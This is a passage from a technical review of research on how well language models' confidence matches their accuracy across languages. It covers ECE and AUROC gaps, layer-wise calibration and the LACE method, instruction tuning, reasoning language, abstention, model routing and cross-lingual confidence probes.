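Seven of the eight models have a lower ECE in English. Olmo3 is the exception, and it is poorly calibrated in English too. Zhou and colleagues estimated the sampling error by redrawing the questions 2,000 times. The resulting ranges for English and the other languages overlap for Phi, Qwen3 and Olmo3, so Qwen3's gap of 1.6 points could be chance. AUROC is higher in English for all eight models, by 6 to 16 points, and only Olmo3's ranges overlap.

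Zhou and colleagues link the size of the ECE gap to the number of languages in the training text. The gap shrank from 5.5 points in Qwen2.5, whose training text covers 29 languages, to 1.6 in Qwen3, whose text covers 119. The AUROC gap did not shrink, measuring 8.1 points in Qwen2.5 and 8.9 in Qwen3. Wider training may have brought Qwen3's level of confidence closer to its accuracy in other languages, but it didn't bring the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in those languages any closer to its ability in English.

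The models also err in opposite directions. Outside English, Llama 3's average confidence was 34.5%, below its accuracy of 41.2%. Its confidence was under 50% on 79% of its correct answers, compared with 26% in English. Aya's average confidence was 77% and its accuracy about 49%, and it was overconfident in English as well. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Meta's later training stages concentrated on English, while Cohere prioritized broad language coverage over calibration. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways.

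### Low error near chance

Llama 3's ECE in Yoruba was 8.2%, the lowest for any language other than English. But its accuracy was 27.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and its AUROC was 58%. Its average confidence was 29.4%, so it gave most answers a similarly low confidence. A user could tell from these scores that its Yoruba answers were generally unreliable, but would get little help in finding the correct ones. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports a similar result for Jais, a model whose Arabic accuracy was only about seven points above chance. Rescaling its probabilities removed most of the calibration error but left 98% of its Arabic answers with confidence close to chance level.

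Belebele contains many more such cases. Llama 3's ECE was 4.0% in English and lower in 15 other language variants, including Lao (2.1%), Oromo (2.4%) and Luganda (2.5%). The model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly in each of those 15. In Japanese, where it answered 67% correctly, its ECE was 29.9%.

These cases complicate the link between calibration and resource level. Zhou and colleagues used each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, as a proxy for its amount of training text. On Belebele, languages with more text had better Brier scores (a rank correlation of −0.59, negative because lower scores are better) and better AUROC (0.66). Zhou and colleagues don't report a correlation with ECE, and their MMMLU results for Llama 3 show little sign of one. The average ECE was 23.0% for the six low-resource languages and 23.8% for the eight high-resource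 languages other than English.

AUROC depends partly on the model's knowledge. When a model guesses, it is right only by luck, and no confidence signal can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. The correlation therefore shows that confidence is less informative in languages with little text, but it doesn't show that the model has a problem with self-knowledge in those languages separate from its weaker knowledge.

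### When the answer format fails

Llama 3's highest ECE on MMMLU, 41.9%, was in Chinese, where its accuracy was 23.1%. This probably reflects a problem with the answer format rather than with self-knowledge. On Belebele, it answered 77% of questions correctly in one Chinese script and 81% in the other. Belebele is easier, but a model that reads Chinese this well should do better than guessing on exam questions.

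The confidence values support the same conclusion. The largest of four probabilities that add up to one is always at least 25%, yet Llama 3's average confidence was 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese. The calculation must therefore have included tokens other than the four option letters, and some of the probability presumably went to those tokens, such as a space or a differently encoded letter. Part of Llama 3's underconfidence outside English could then come from how it writes its answers. Reporting how much probability falls on the option letters, as *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* does, would help determine whether this is the case.

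Other results are even harder to explain by ignorance, since guessing should give an accuracy of about 25%. Mistral got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right, and DeepSeek got 1.1% of the Korean ones. On Belebele, Llama 3 scored below 2% in Burmese, Armenian and Georgian. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance, but their averages include these languages. Leaving out every language with accuracy below 25% lowers Mistral's non-English ECE from 34.2% to 25.8%, not far above its 23.9% in English. DeepSeek's falls from 26.2% to 19.3%. Llama 3's stays at about 22%, since only Chinese is left out.

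Some of the ECE values are also too high for the usual definition. If each bin counts in proportion to its size, ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score:

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2 \;\le\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{Brier}$$

The left inequality holds because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The right one holds because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin, but not in the Brier score. Mistral's Brier score in Bengali was 0.117, so its ECE can be at most 34%, but the published figure is 49.7%. The calculation may have given every bin equal weight, so that a few answers at an unusual confidence level would count as much as hundreds at a common one.

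The size of the ECE gap is therefore much less certain than the English advantage in AUROC. Zhou and colleagues also scored Llama 3 on a smaller sample in two other ways, first by the probability of each option's full text and then by the letter in the model's generated text. English remained ahead, but the ECE gap fell from 18.5 points to 6.9 and 5.5. Accuracy outside English was only 31% and 27% in these runs, which is again close to chance.

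### Better calibration before the last layer

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to find where calibration deteriorates, reading at every layer the probability of the letter the model finally chose. The answer and its correctness stay the same across layers, and only the confidence changes.

In English, calibration improved with depth and was best at the last layer. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi) similarly found that models adjust their confidence in the later layers on MMLU, the English original of these exam questions. In most other languages, calibration was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, and then got worse. Reading Llama 3's confidence from layer 29 lowered ECE by more than 13 points in German and more than 16 in Hindi.

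Zhou and colleagues explain this by the shared representations that earlier studies found in the middle layers. They propose that the late-intermediate layers still contain a confidence signal common to many languages, and that the last layers adapt it to English because the final stages of training were mostly in English. They say this is consistent with the data, but they did not test it by intervention. The answer format could produce the same pattern. If the last layers move probability from the answer letter to other ways of writing the answer, confidence would drop in those layers for exactly the languages where the format causes trouble.

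A lower ECE at an intermediate layer could also be a coincidence, because confidence varies between layers and one may match the model's accuracy by chance. AUROC helps to rule this out, since it doesn't change when all confidence values are raised or lowered together. With the single layer that had the lowest average ECE, AUROC rose from 64.1% to 71.4% for Llama 3 and from 65.2% to 84.6% for the 70B version. These Llama layers evidently contain information about correctness that the final probabilities lack. Aya's AUROC fell slightly, from 68.3% to 66.7%.

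Zhou and colleagues turned the finding into a method called LACE, for Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble. It needs no further training of the model:

1. Take 1,000 questions with known answers in one language and compute the ECE at every layer.
2. Keep all layers with a lower ECE than the last layer.
3. For a new question in that language, average the probabilities from the layers kept.
4. If desired, correct the result with a method such as isotonic regression, which maps each confidence value to the accuracy observed at that level without reversing their order.

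The table shows the results on MMMLU, in percent.

| Source of confidence | Llama 3 8B, ECE | AUROC | Llama 3 70B, ECE | AUROC | Aya, ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 65.2 | 24.4 | 68.3 |
| Last layer, isotonic regression | 20.2 | 63.5 | 19.0 | 65.1 | 9.2 | 68.1 |
| LACE | 6.0 | 72.9 | 6.1 | 79.4 | 11.4 | 68.4 |
| LACE, isotonic regression | 3.1 | 69.1 | 2.8 | 78.8 | 3.5 | 67.1 |

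LACE improved both calibration and discrimination for the two Llama models. For Aya, it mostly reduced overconfidence, and isotonic regression on the last layer did that slightly better. The comparison in the last row somewhat favours LACE, because its correction is fitted separately to each language, while the last layer gets one correction for all languages. Fitting the last layer's correction to each language too would make the comparison fairer.

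With LACE, mislabelling the language of 20% of the questions raised Llama 3's ECE only from 6.0% to 6.3%. The choice of layers is more sensitive to the data. The layers chosen with 500 labelled questions per language were nearly the same as those chosen with 1,000, but with 100 questions only about half overlapped. Layers chosen on Belebele lowered Llama 3's ECE on MMMLU to 15.6%, a much smaller reduction than with layers chosen on MMMLU.

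### Confidence after a chain of thought

Zhou and colleagues also had Llama 3 write out its reasoning on MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems, with 250 problems in each of eight languages. They do not say which language the model wrote its reasoning in. If it used the language of each problem, the results can't separate the effect of the reasoning language from that of the question language.

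They measured confidence in four ways. The first was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the generated text, and the second was the average margin between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. For the third, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was correct and took the probability of "True". For the fourth, they asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 9. The figures are again percentages.

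| | English | Average elsewhere | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.6 | 42.1 | 14.0 |
| ECE, mean token probability | 18.9 | 42.9 | 73.3 |
| ECE, margin | 15.9 | 41.1 | 70.7 |
| ECE, probability of "True" | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| ECE, rating from 1 to 9 | 12.8 | 23.8 | 30.4 |

The two measures based on token probabilities did worst outside English. They average over all the text the model writes, so they depend largely on how predictable its wording is, and a Bengali chain of thought can use very predictable words and still reach the wrong number.

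The probability of "True" almost closed the gap. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a defect of the method. The follow-up question was always in English, and they argue that this drowned out the signal from the answer. The numbers don't fit that explanation well. If ECE is weighted properly, it is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The average probability of "True" must then have been at least 54.6% in English and at most 26.2% in Bengali. A measure that ignored the language of the answer would not have dropped so far. Asking in English may instead have helped the model judge its answers, though AUROC figures would be needed to show that it could tell right answers from wrong ones within Bengali.

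The late-intermediate layers had a lower ECE here too, but part of that gain is probably due to the coincidence described above. In a run with 18% accuracy in Bengali, taking the margin at layer 23 instead of the last layer reduced ECE from 66.0% to 1.6%. Any layer with margins close to 18% would have a similarly low ECE, even if those margins contained no information about which answers were right. On the maths problems, LACE halved the average ECE outside English, from 38.4% to 19.3%, but raised it in English from 14.8% to 18.1%. This experiment had only 100 problems per language, so some of the layers LACE selected may have looked better by chance.

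### How instruction tuning raises confidence

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the final stages of training damage calibration outside English. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined one of these stages, instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses. In this study, the examples were mostly in high-resource languages. They tested three base models before and after tuning on GlobalMMLU, a version of the exam questions in 42 languages. They computed a probability for each answer option, rescaled these to add up to one, and measured calibration with the weighted form of ECE. The table shows the results for one tuning dataset, OpenHermes, in percent.

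| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Accuracy, tuned with smoothing | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 32.6 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 5.1 | 31.7 | 4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4 | 37.2 | 37.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.8 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

Gemma's accuracy rose by less than five points, while its ECE rose by almost 27. In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not include, accuracy stayed level and confidence rose. Tuning a model in one set of languages can therefore raise its confidence in another language without improving its accuracy there.

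The pattern was less uniform on MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages with up to ten options per question. Gemma's accuracy rose from 13.7% to 25.3%, but its calibration worsened, with ECE rising from 4.0% to 17.1%. Mistral became both more accurate and better calibrated, with ECE falling from 15.0% to 13.2%.

Label smoothing changes the target that the model learns to predict. Normally the correct token $y$ has a target probability of 1 and every other token has 0, so the training always rewards more confidence in the correct token. Smoothing takes away a share $\beta$ and spreads it evenly over all $K$ possible outputs:

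$$q_k = (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[k = y] + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target probability for the correct token is just over 0.9, and exceeding it increases the training loss. In the main comparisons, smoothing reduced ECE for every model and dataset on both tests, with almost no loss of accuracy. It did not always restore the base model's calibration. On MMLU-ProX, Gemma's ECE with smoothing was 8.7%, about half the value without it but still twice that of the base model. Ahuja and colleagues had already found a similar benefit in XLM-R, where smoothing during English training reduced average ECE in other languages on a commonsense task from 20.1% to 5.5%.

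Huang and colleagues report no AUROC, so smoothing may have only lowered confidence overall. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved discrimination but worsened the calibration of internal confidence. Tuned models may thus be better at ranking their answers by reliability but too confident overall, an error that smoothing can correct.

These experiments found overconfidence, whereas Zhou and colleagues found underconfidence in Llama 3. Zhou and colleagues tested Meta's own tuned version, which may explain some of the difference, but the scoring may also matter. Huang and colleagues rescaled the probabilities over the answer options, so probability on other tokens could not lower the measured confidence. This makes it more likely that the answer format caused some of Llama 3's apparent underconfidence outside English.

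A model's calibration need not be worse outside English, at least for languages with plenty of text. *Zuse* (2026) presents a model for European languages that outputs probabilities for use in decisions. On one group of items, the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points across languages, about what sampling noise alone would produce. Its calibration differed much more between tasks. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested models of the same kind in low-resource languages as well and found worse calibration there. *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2026) improved calibration outside English by adding a few cheaply translated examples during training or when fitting a correction to the model's confidence.

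## Keeping the question and changing the language of reasoning

Zhou and colleagues found that calibration is generally worse outside English, but their main tests involved no written reasoning. Alfarano and colleagues isolated the reasoning language more directly. They gave models multiple-choice questions in 22 languages, drawn from two human-curated datasets, and had them reason at length before answering. In some runs, they kept the question in its original language but told the model to reason in English. They compared nine ways of estimating the model's uncertainty about its answer.

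For questions in low-resource languages, the estimates improved substantially when the model reasoned in English. This also closed the gap between low- and high-resource languages, so the reasoning language mattered more than the question language. Alfarano and colleagues infer that models largely understand questions in low-resource languages, and that their confidence is unreliable mainly because they generate text badly in those languages.

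The result is good evidence that the reasoning language affects how useful a model's confidence is. The inference about understanding is less certain, partly because reasoning in English also changes how many questions a model gets right.

### Better confidence or better answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. It works out some of the answers and guesses the rest, and it always assigns higher confidence to the answers it works out than to its guesses. It works out more answers when it reasons in English.

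| Reasoning language | Worked out | Lucky guesses | Wrong guesses | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 20 | 20 | 60 | 40% | 0.75 |
| English | 60 | 10 | 30 | 70% | 0.93 |

The model can tell equally well in both languages whether it is guessing. Its AUROC is still higher when it reasons in English, because lucky guesses make up only a seventh of its right answers, compared with half in Swahili. A higher AUROC alone therefore doesn't show that reasoning in English gives a model better self-knowledge.

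A better check would compare AUROC only on the questions where the model chose the same option in both conditions. Accuracy would then be identical, and any difference in AUROC would have to come from the confidence values. Drawing samples with the same accuracy from both conditions wouldn't solve the problem, since AUROC doesn't depend on the share of right answers.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on short answers in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*. Ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered questions in six languages, and each model then judged whether its own answer was correct. The answer stayed the same while the language of the instruction to judge it changed. Averaged over all settings, AUROC differed between instruction languages by at most 0.02 and ECE by at most 0.04. Confidence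 in individual answers could change far more. One correct French answer received a confidence of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

Answering in English did not help much in this study either. On two of the three tests, AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.03 when the answer was in the same language as the question or the judging instruction. On general-knowledge questions, calibration was worst when the question was in another language and the answer was in English. These models wrote short answers with little or no reasoning, so the benefit Alfarano and colleagues found may depend on a long English reasoning trace, which gives the model more to base its confidence on.

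Compliance with language instructions and the choice of grader both matter for any study of this kind. In a sample that Yeom and colleagues checked by hand, the models complied with only 34% of requests to answer in English. Grading by a language model can hide a gap in accuracy between languages. On exam questions, accuracy was 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones when the researchers compared the chosen option with the answer key, but only 3.8 points higher when another language model did the grading. Alfarano and colleagues avoided model graders, which makes their comparison between languages more trustworthy.

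### Reading the question and reasoning about it

To separate understanding from generation, a study also needs a condition with both the question and the reasoning in English. Comparing that condition with one that has a Swahili question and English reasoning measures what the model loses by reading Swahili. Keeping the Swahili question and switching the reasoning to Swahili then measures what it loses by reasoning in Swahili.

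In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) ran all three conditions but measured accuracy, not confidence. They trained four base models on the same 20,000 English reasoning traces and tested them on MATH-500, a set of math problems, in English and nine other languages. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Base model | All English | Other question language, English reasoning | Question and reasoning in the other language | Swahili question, English reasoning | Swahili question and reasoning |
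|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.2 | 80.4 | 32.3 | 50.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 92.2 | 81.4 | 12.6 | 45.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.6 | 90.4 | 62.0 | 71.4 | 21.2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 76.6 | 74.4 | 39.7 | 67.0 | 40.4 |

Qwen3-8B lost 4 points on average when it read the question in another language, and another 28 when it also reasoned in that language. This fits the view that the reasoning language matters more. In Swahili, however, the model lost 23 points from reading and 50 from reasoning, so it also had substantial trouble understanding the questions. When the model reasoned in English, it also wrote its solution in English, but this probably made little difference because the answers were mathematical.

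The table also shows how training affects the two losses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is Qwen2.5-7B with further training on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text in English and Chinese. The extra training slightly improved English reasoning about questions in other languages but sharply reduced accuracy when the model reasoned in those languages. Even in Chinese, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 39.8%. Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, whose original training covered well over a hundred languages, kept more of their English accuracy in both conditions.

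Making the model larger mostly helped it understand questions in other languages, rather than reason in those languages. Barua and colleagues compared DeepSeek's distilled models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. When the larger models reasoned in English, they were nearly as accurate on questions in languages with medium or large amounts of training text as on English questions, but not on questions in Marathi, Telugu or Swahili. When the 32B model reasoned in the language of the question, it did no better in any of the nine languages than the 7B model did in English.

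Some of this loss comes from a lack of suitable training examples. Barua and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B's base model on 1,000 traces translated into a single language, in place of the 20,000 English ones. In Telugu, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 15.3% on competition problems and from 15.5% to 34.0% on exam questions. French did not benefit, and accuracy on the exam questions fell from 66.2% to 59.5%. Training can therefore improve a model's poor reasoning in Telugu, and a fairly modest amount may also change the model's calibration results.

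The types of error also differed. When a 70B model reasoned in English about questions in other languages, fewer than 1% of its errors were failures to produce usable output, such as endless repetition, compared with 11.3% when it reasoned in the question's language. A system can catch many of these failures without a confidence score, because the trace loops or never reaches an answer. If a study counts them as wrong answers with low confidence, part of the measured discrimination between right and wrong answers comes from these easy cases.

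### Why understanding may still be the problem

*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Alfarano and colleagues. Its models already reasoned mostly in English. The researchers inserted a correct English translation of the question at the start of the trace, introduced by "I understand the question as", and let the model continue. For Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy on easier Swahili mathematics problems from 29.3% to 88.0%. Accuracy on English problems barely changed, from 96.5% to 95.2%. On multiple-choice science questions in Swahili, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 73.5%.

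Kang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between languages to failures of understanding. They also found that a model's reasoning accuracy in a language had a correlation of 0.95 with how well it translated that language into English, across ten languages and five models.

Kang and colleagues use "generation" to mean writing the final response after an English trace, while Alfarano and colleagues also include the reasoning itself. Moving from Swahili to English reasoning can therefore bring a large improvement, and adding a correct translation can bring another. Barua and colleagues' results include both effects. At least for a small model such as Qwen3-4B, the Swahili figures rule out the possibility that understanding is largely intact once the model reasons in English.

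Better uncertainty estimates don't imply good understanding. A model can misread a question and still usefully signal that its answer is uncertain. The traces that Kang and Kim examined often contained such doubt, and Kang and colleagues found signals of this kind useful for detecting misunderstandings. English reasoning might improve uncertainty estimates because the model expresses this doubt more clearly in English, even when it understands the question no better.

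An experiment could test this by scoring the model's uncertainty estimates in all three conditions. If the estimates were as good for a Swahili question with English reasoning as for its English translation, misunderstanding the question would not be harming them much. Swapping finished traces between languages would also help, since it holds the content of the reasoning fixed.

*Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) compared original and translated questions, but the models answered directly, without a chain of thought. For Qwen3-4B, translating reading questions from Urdu and Yoruba into English raised accuracy from 46.0% to 85.4% and lowered ECE from 9.4% to 6.5%. On a harder exam, translation raised accuracy from 28.6% to 35.9% but worsened calibration, with ECE rising from 12.8% to 18.2%.

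The results for Llama-3.1-8B on the reading questions are harder to interpret. With everything supposedly in English, the model answered 82% of the questions correctly when the originals were in high-resource languages, but only 44% when they were in Urdu or Yoruba. The test has the same questions in every language, so good translations should have produced nearly the same English questions in both cases.

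### How much of the gap remains in stronger models

Most of these experiments used small open models, but *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading models from late 2025, in 43 languages. Its 25 multiple-choice questions came from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, with official translations into every language. Each model answered every question five times. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 averaged 95.7%, ranging from 90.4% to 100% across languages. Claude averaged 96.6%, ranging from 88.0% in Greek to 100% in several languages, including English, Georgian and Turkish.

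English had no consistent advantage for GPT-5.1. Its accuracy was 96.8% in English and 100% in German, and without reasoning it did slightly worse in English than its average across languages. One question changes a language's score by four percentage points, so small differences mean little. The test also leaves out languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, in which smaller models have the most trouble. The accuracy gap has become small for strong models on questions of this difficulty, at least in languages with official PISA translations.

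Sapenov and Savelka did not measure confidence, and their data would allow only a rough estimate of it. In a language with 96% accuracy, a model gets 120 answers right and five wrong, and all five errors may come from the same question. Testing whether a strong model recognises its errors equally well in every language requires questions hard enough to produce many errors.

Sapenov and Savelka also found that Claude reasoned about some Kazakh questions partly in Russian, sometimes switching languages within a single response. They noticed this because one of them speaks both languages. When a study doesn't set the reasoning language, researchers can't assume that the model reasons in either English or the language of the question.

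### Whether longer reasoning helps confidence

English reasoning may improve confidence because it lets a model explore the problem properly, whereas a Swahili trace is more likely to break down. Research in English gives some support to this explanation. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked a 32B DeepSeek model for an answer and a confidence percentage. They controlled how long it reasoned by cutting the trace at a token limit, or by adding "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped early.

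Without reasoning, the AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.56, close to guessing. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning, it rose to 0.80, while accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Part of the AUROC gain could come from the higher accuracy, but on the 126 questions about facts, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy went only from 51% to 53%. Reasoning therefore made the stated confidence better at separating correct from incorrect answers at nearly equal accuracy. A comparison between reasoning languages also needs to measure this separation at similar accuracy.

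A second model that read only the trace could reconstruct much the same confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model's stated confidence summarises the alternatives it has written down, and that it has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty to draw on. The second claim is too strong, because the AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without reasoning is above chance, and Zhou and colleagues found information about correctness in intermediate layers that the final probabilities lacked. But if stated confidence depends largely on the trace's content, the language of the trace could well affect it.

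More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models assigned a higher probability to their chosen option after reasoning, even when the option was wrong. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose much more. The models became more confident in wrong answers when more reasoning could not supply the missing fact.

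These results are compatible with those of Podolak and Verma. A few hundred tokens of reasoning can help a model rank its answers by reliability, which improves AUROC, while much longer reasoning can raise its confidence in all of them, which worsens ECE if the model is already overconfident. Mei and colleagues sometimes corrected this overconfidence by having a model look for flaws in a finished trace before giving its confidence. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

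The effect of response length is hard to compare across languages because the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. For a model trained on English traces, Barua and colleagues found a correlation across languages of −0.82 between average response length in tokens and accuracy, but only −0.16 when they measured length in bytes. A limit of 500 tokens may therefore allow less reasoning in Telugu than in English, so an experimenter who sets the same limit for both may change the amount of reasoning as well as the language.

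### Deciding when to abstain

Some systems answer only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstain. For these systems, it matters less whether English reasoning improves self-knowledge or only accuracy. In the example with 100 questions, the model recognised its guesses equally well in both languages, but a system that withheld every guess would give 20 answers with Swahili reasoning and 60 with English reasoning, all of them correct.

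Alfarano and colleagues found that confidence estimates based on token probabilities worked best for smaller models, while the model's stated confidence worked best for larger ones. This is convenient because many of the largest models are available only through services that don't provide token probabilities. But a method chosen on a small model may be the wrong one for its larger successor.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3 was so underconfident outside English that a confidence threshold of 50% would withhold most of its correct non-English answers. Setting the threshold separately for each language would avoid much of this loss, but it requires questions with known answers in every language.

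A system can also translate a question when the model may have misunderstood it. Kang and colleagues trained a detector for misunderstandings and inserted an English translation only when the detector flagged one. Translating only about a fifth of the questions raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy over ten languages from 81.1% to 88.0%, close to the 89.4% it reached with every question translated.

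### Sending hard questions to a larger model

Confidence also determines how much computation a question gets in systems that try a small model first and pass uncertain questions to a larger one. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, simulated such a system with three pairs of models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the large ones 3 to 4 billion. They measured confidence as the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely options. The system pooled the questions from all four languages and sent those with the smallest margins to the larger model.

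Low confidence is useful here only if the larger model can correct the error. Otherwise, passing the question on wastes money. Hossen and colleagues therefore measured how well a small margin identified questions that the small model got wrong and the large one got right. The average AUROC was 0.71 for classifying texts by topic, 0.61 for reading comprehension, and 0.51 for knowledge and reasoning questions. When the system passed on half of the questions, using the margin beat choosing them at random by 1.4 to 5.6 points on the first two tasks. On knowledge and reasoning questions, only one of the three model pairs showed a clear gain, of 1.1 points.

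The share of questions that reached the larger model differed between languages by up to 30.33 percentage points. A difference can be fair, since a language should get more help if the small model makes more errors in it that the larger model can correct. To test whether the uneven allocation was worthwhile, Hossen and colleagues gave every language the same quota and ranked questions only within each language. Overall accuracy hardly fell, so the uneven allocation had brought almost no benefit. Equal quotas did not guarantee equal accuracy, however, because the models were still better in some languages than in others.

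The small models in this experiment chose an option without writing any reasoning. The results of Alfarano and colleagues suggest that English reasoning makes confidence more comparable between languages. If so, it could also make a single ranking fairer, but the small model would have to write a chain of thought for every question, which would use up part of the savings.

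## A confidence probe trained in one language and tested in others

Setting a separate confidence threshold for each language requires questions with known answers in all of them. Learning a confidence estimate in one language and using it in the others would require fewer such questions. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) tried this in *Shared Doubt* with a linear probe, which uses a model's hidden states to estimate whether its answer is right.

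### How the probe works

A linear probe has one weight for each number in a hidden state. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and a higher total means the answer is more likely to be right. The experimenter fits the weights on questions with known answers and leaves the language model unchanged. Because the calculation is so simple, a probe can only pick up information that the hidden states already contain in a fairly direct form.

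The probe in this study starts by averaging the hidden states $h_\ell$ of all $L$ layers. It learns a number $w_\ell$ for each layer, and a softmax turns these numbers into the layers' shares $\alpha_\ell$ of the average. A vector of weights $v$ and a constant $b$ then give a score, which the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts into a confidence between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{w_\ell}}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} e^{w_k}}, \qquad \bar h = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad \hat p = \sigma(v^\top \bar h + b)$$

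Kyriakou and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 5,237 factual questions from MKQA and 4,215 exam questions from Global-MMLU that make sense without answer options. The models wrote short answers, which GPT-4.1 or its smaller version marked as right or wrong. These marks agreed with native speakers' marks 90% of the time, although in Japanese the GPT models marked over a third of the correct answers wrong.

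The researchers trained the probe in French. This let them test it on a closely related language (Spanish) and on the models' main training language (English), as well as on Polish, Russian and Japanese. They also trained a probe in each test language for comparison.

### Results by language

The table shows the results for Qwen3, with hidden states from the last token of the answer. Figures in brackets are for a probe trained in the test language.

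| Language | MKQA, accuracy | MKQA, AUROC | MKQA, ECE | Exam, accuracy | Exam, AUROC | Exam, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 0.18 | 0.82 (0.83) | 0.20 (0.11) | 0.26 | 0.74 (0.77) | 0.21 (0.17) |
| English | 0.26 | 0.70 (0.78) | 0.22 (0.13) | 0.40 | 0.72 (0.76) | 0.24 (0.19) |
| Polish | 0.16 | 0.73 (0.82) | 0.24 (0.11) | 0.23 | 0.75 (0.79) | 0.27 (0.16) |
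| Russian | 0.13 | 0.80 (0.79) | 0.16 (0.11) | 0.22 | 0.72 (0.80) | 0.42 (0.14) |
| Japanese | 0.12 | 0.64 (0.87) | 0.16 (0.07) | 0.22 | 0.72 (0.79) | 0.31 (0.16) |

On MKQA, the French probe separated right from wrong answers about as well in Spanish as in French, and much worse in Japanese. Results for the languages in between did not strictly follow their similarity to French, since the probe did better in Russian than in English. Kyriakou and colleagues also trained probes in each of the other five languages. Across all pairs of training and test languages, AUROC generally fell as the languages became less similar, but ECE showed no such trend.

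Some of the apparent effect of distance between languages may come from languages in which probes fail. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tested probes across 17 languages and found a correlation of −0.66 between how well they transferred and grammatical distance. In four of the languages, including Hindi and Arabic, the probe did no better than guessing even when tested on the language it was trained on. Without those four, the correlation weakened to −0.47.

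The next table compares the French probe with two methods that need no training: the average probability of the answer's tokens (token likelihood) and the confidence Qwen3 stated when asked in the test language. The figures are averages over the five test languages.

| Method | MKQA, AUROC | MKQA, ECE | Exam, AUROC | Exam, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French probe | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Token likelihood | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
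| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Token likelihood separated right from wrong answers at least as well as the probe, so the probe's main advantage was calibration. The calibration comparison favours the probe because it was trained on French answers labelled right or wrong. A fairer comparison would use the same labels to calibrate the likelihoods before applying them to other languages.

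Another confidence measure was the probability Qwen3 assigned to "true" when judging its own answer. On MKQA, its ECE almost equalled the model's accuracy in every language, as happens when confidence is close to zero for every answer. Its AUROC in Spanish was 0.30, worse than guessing.

### Why calibration transfers differently

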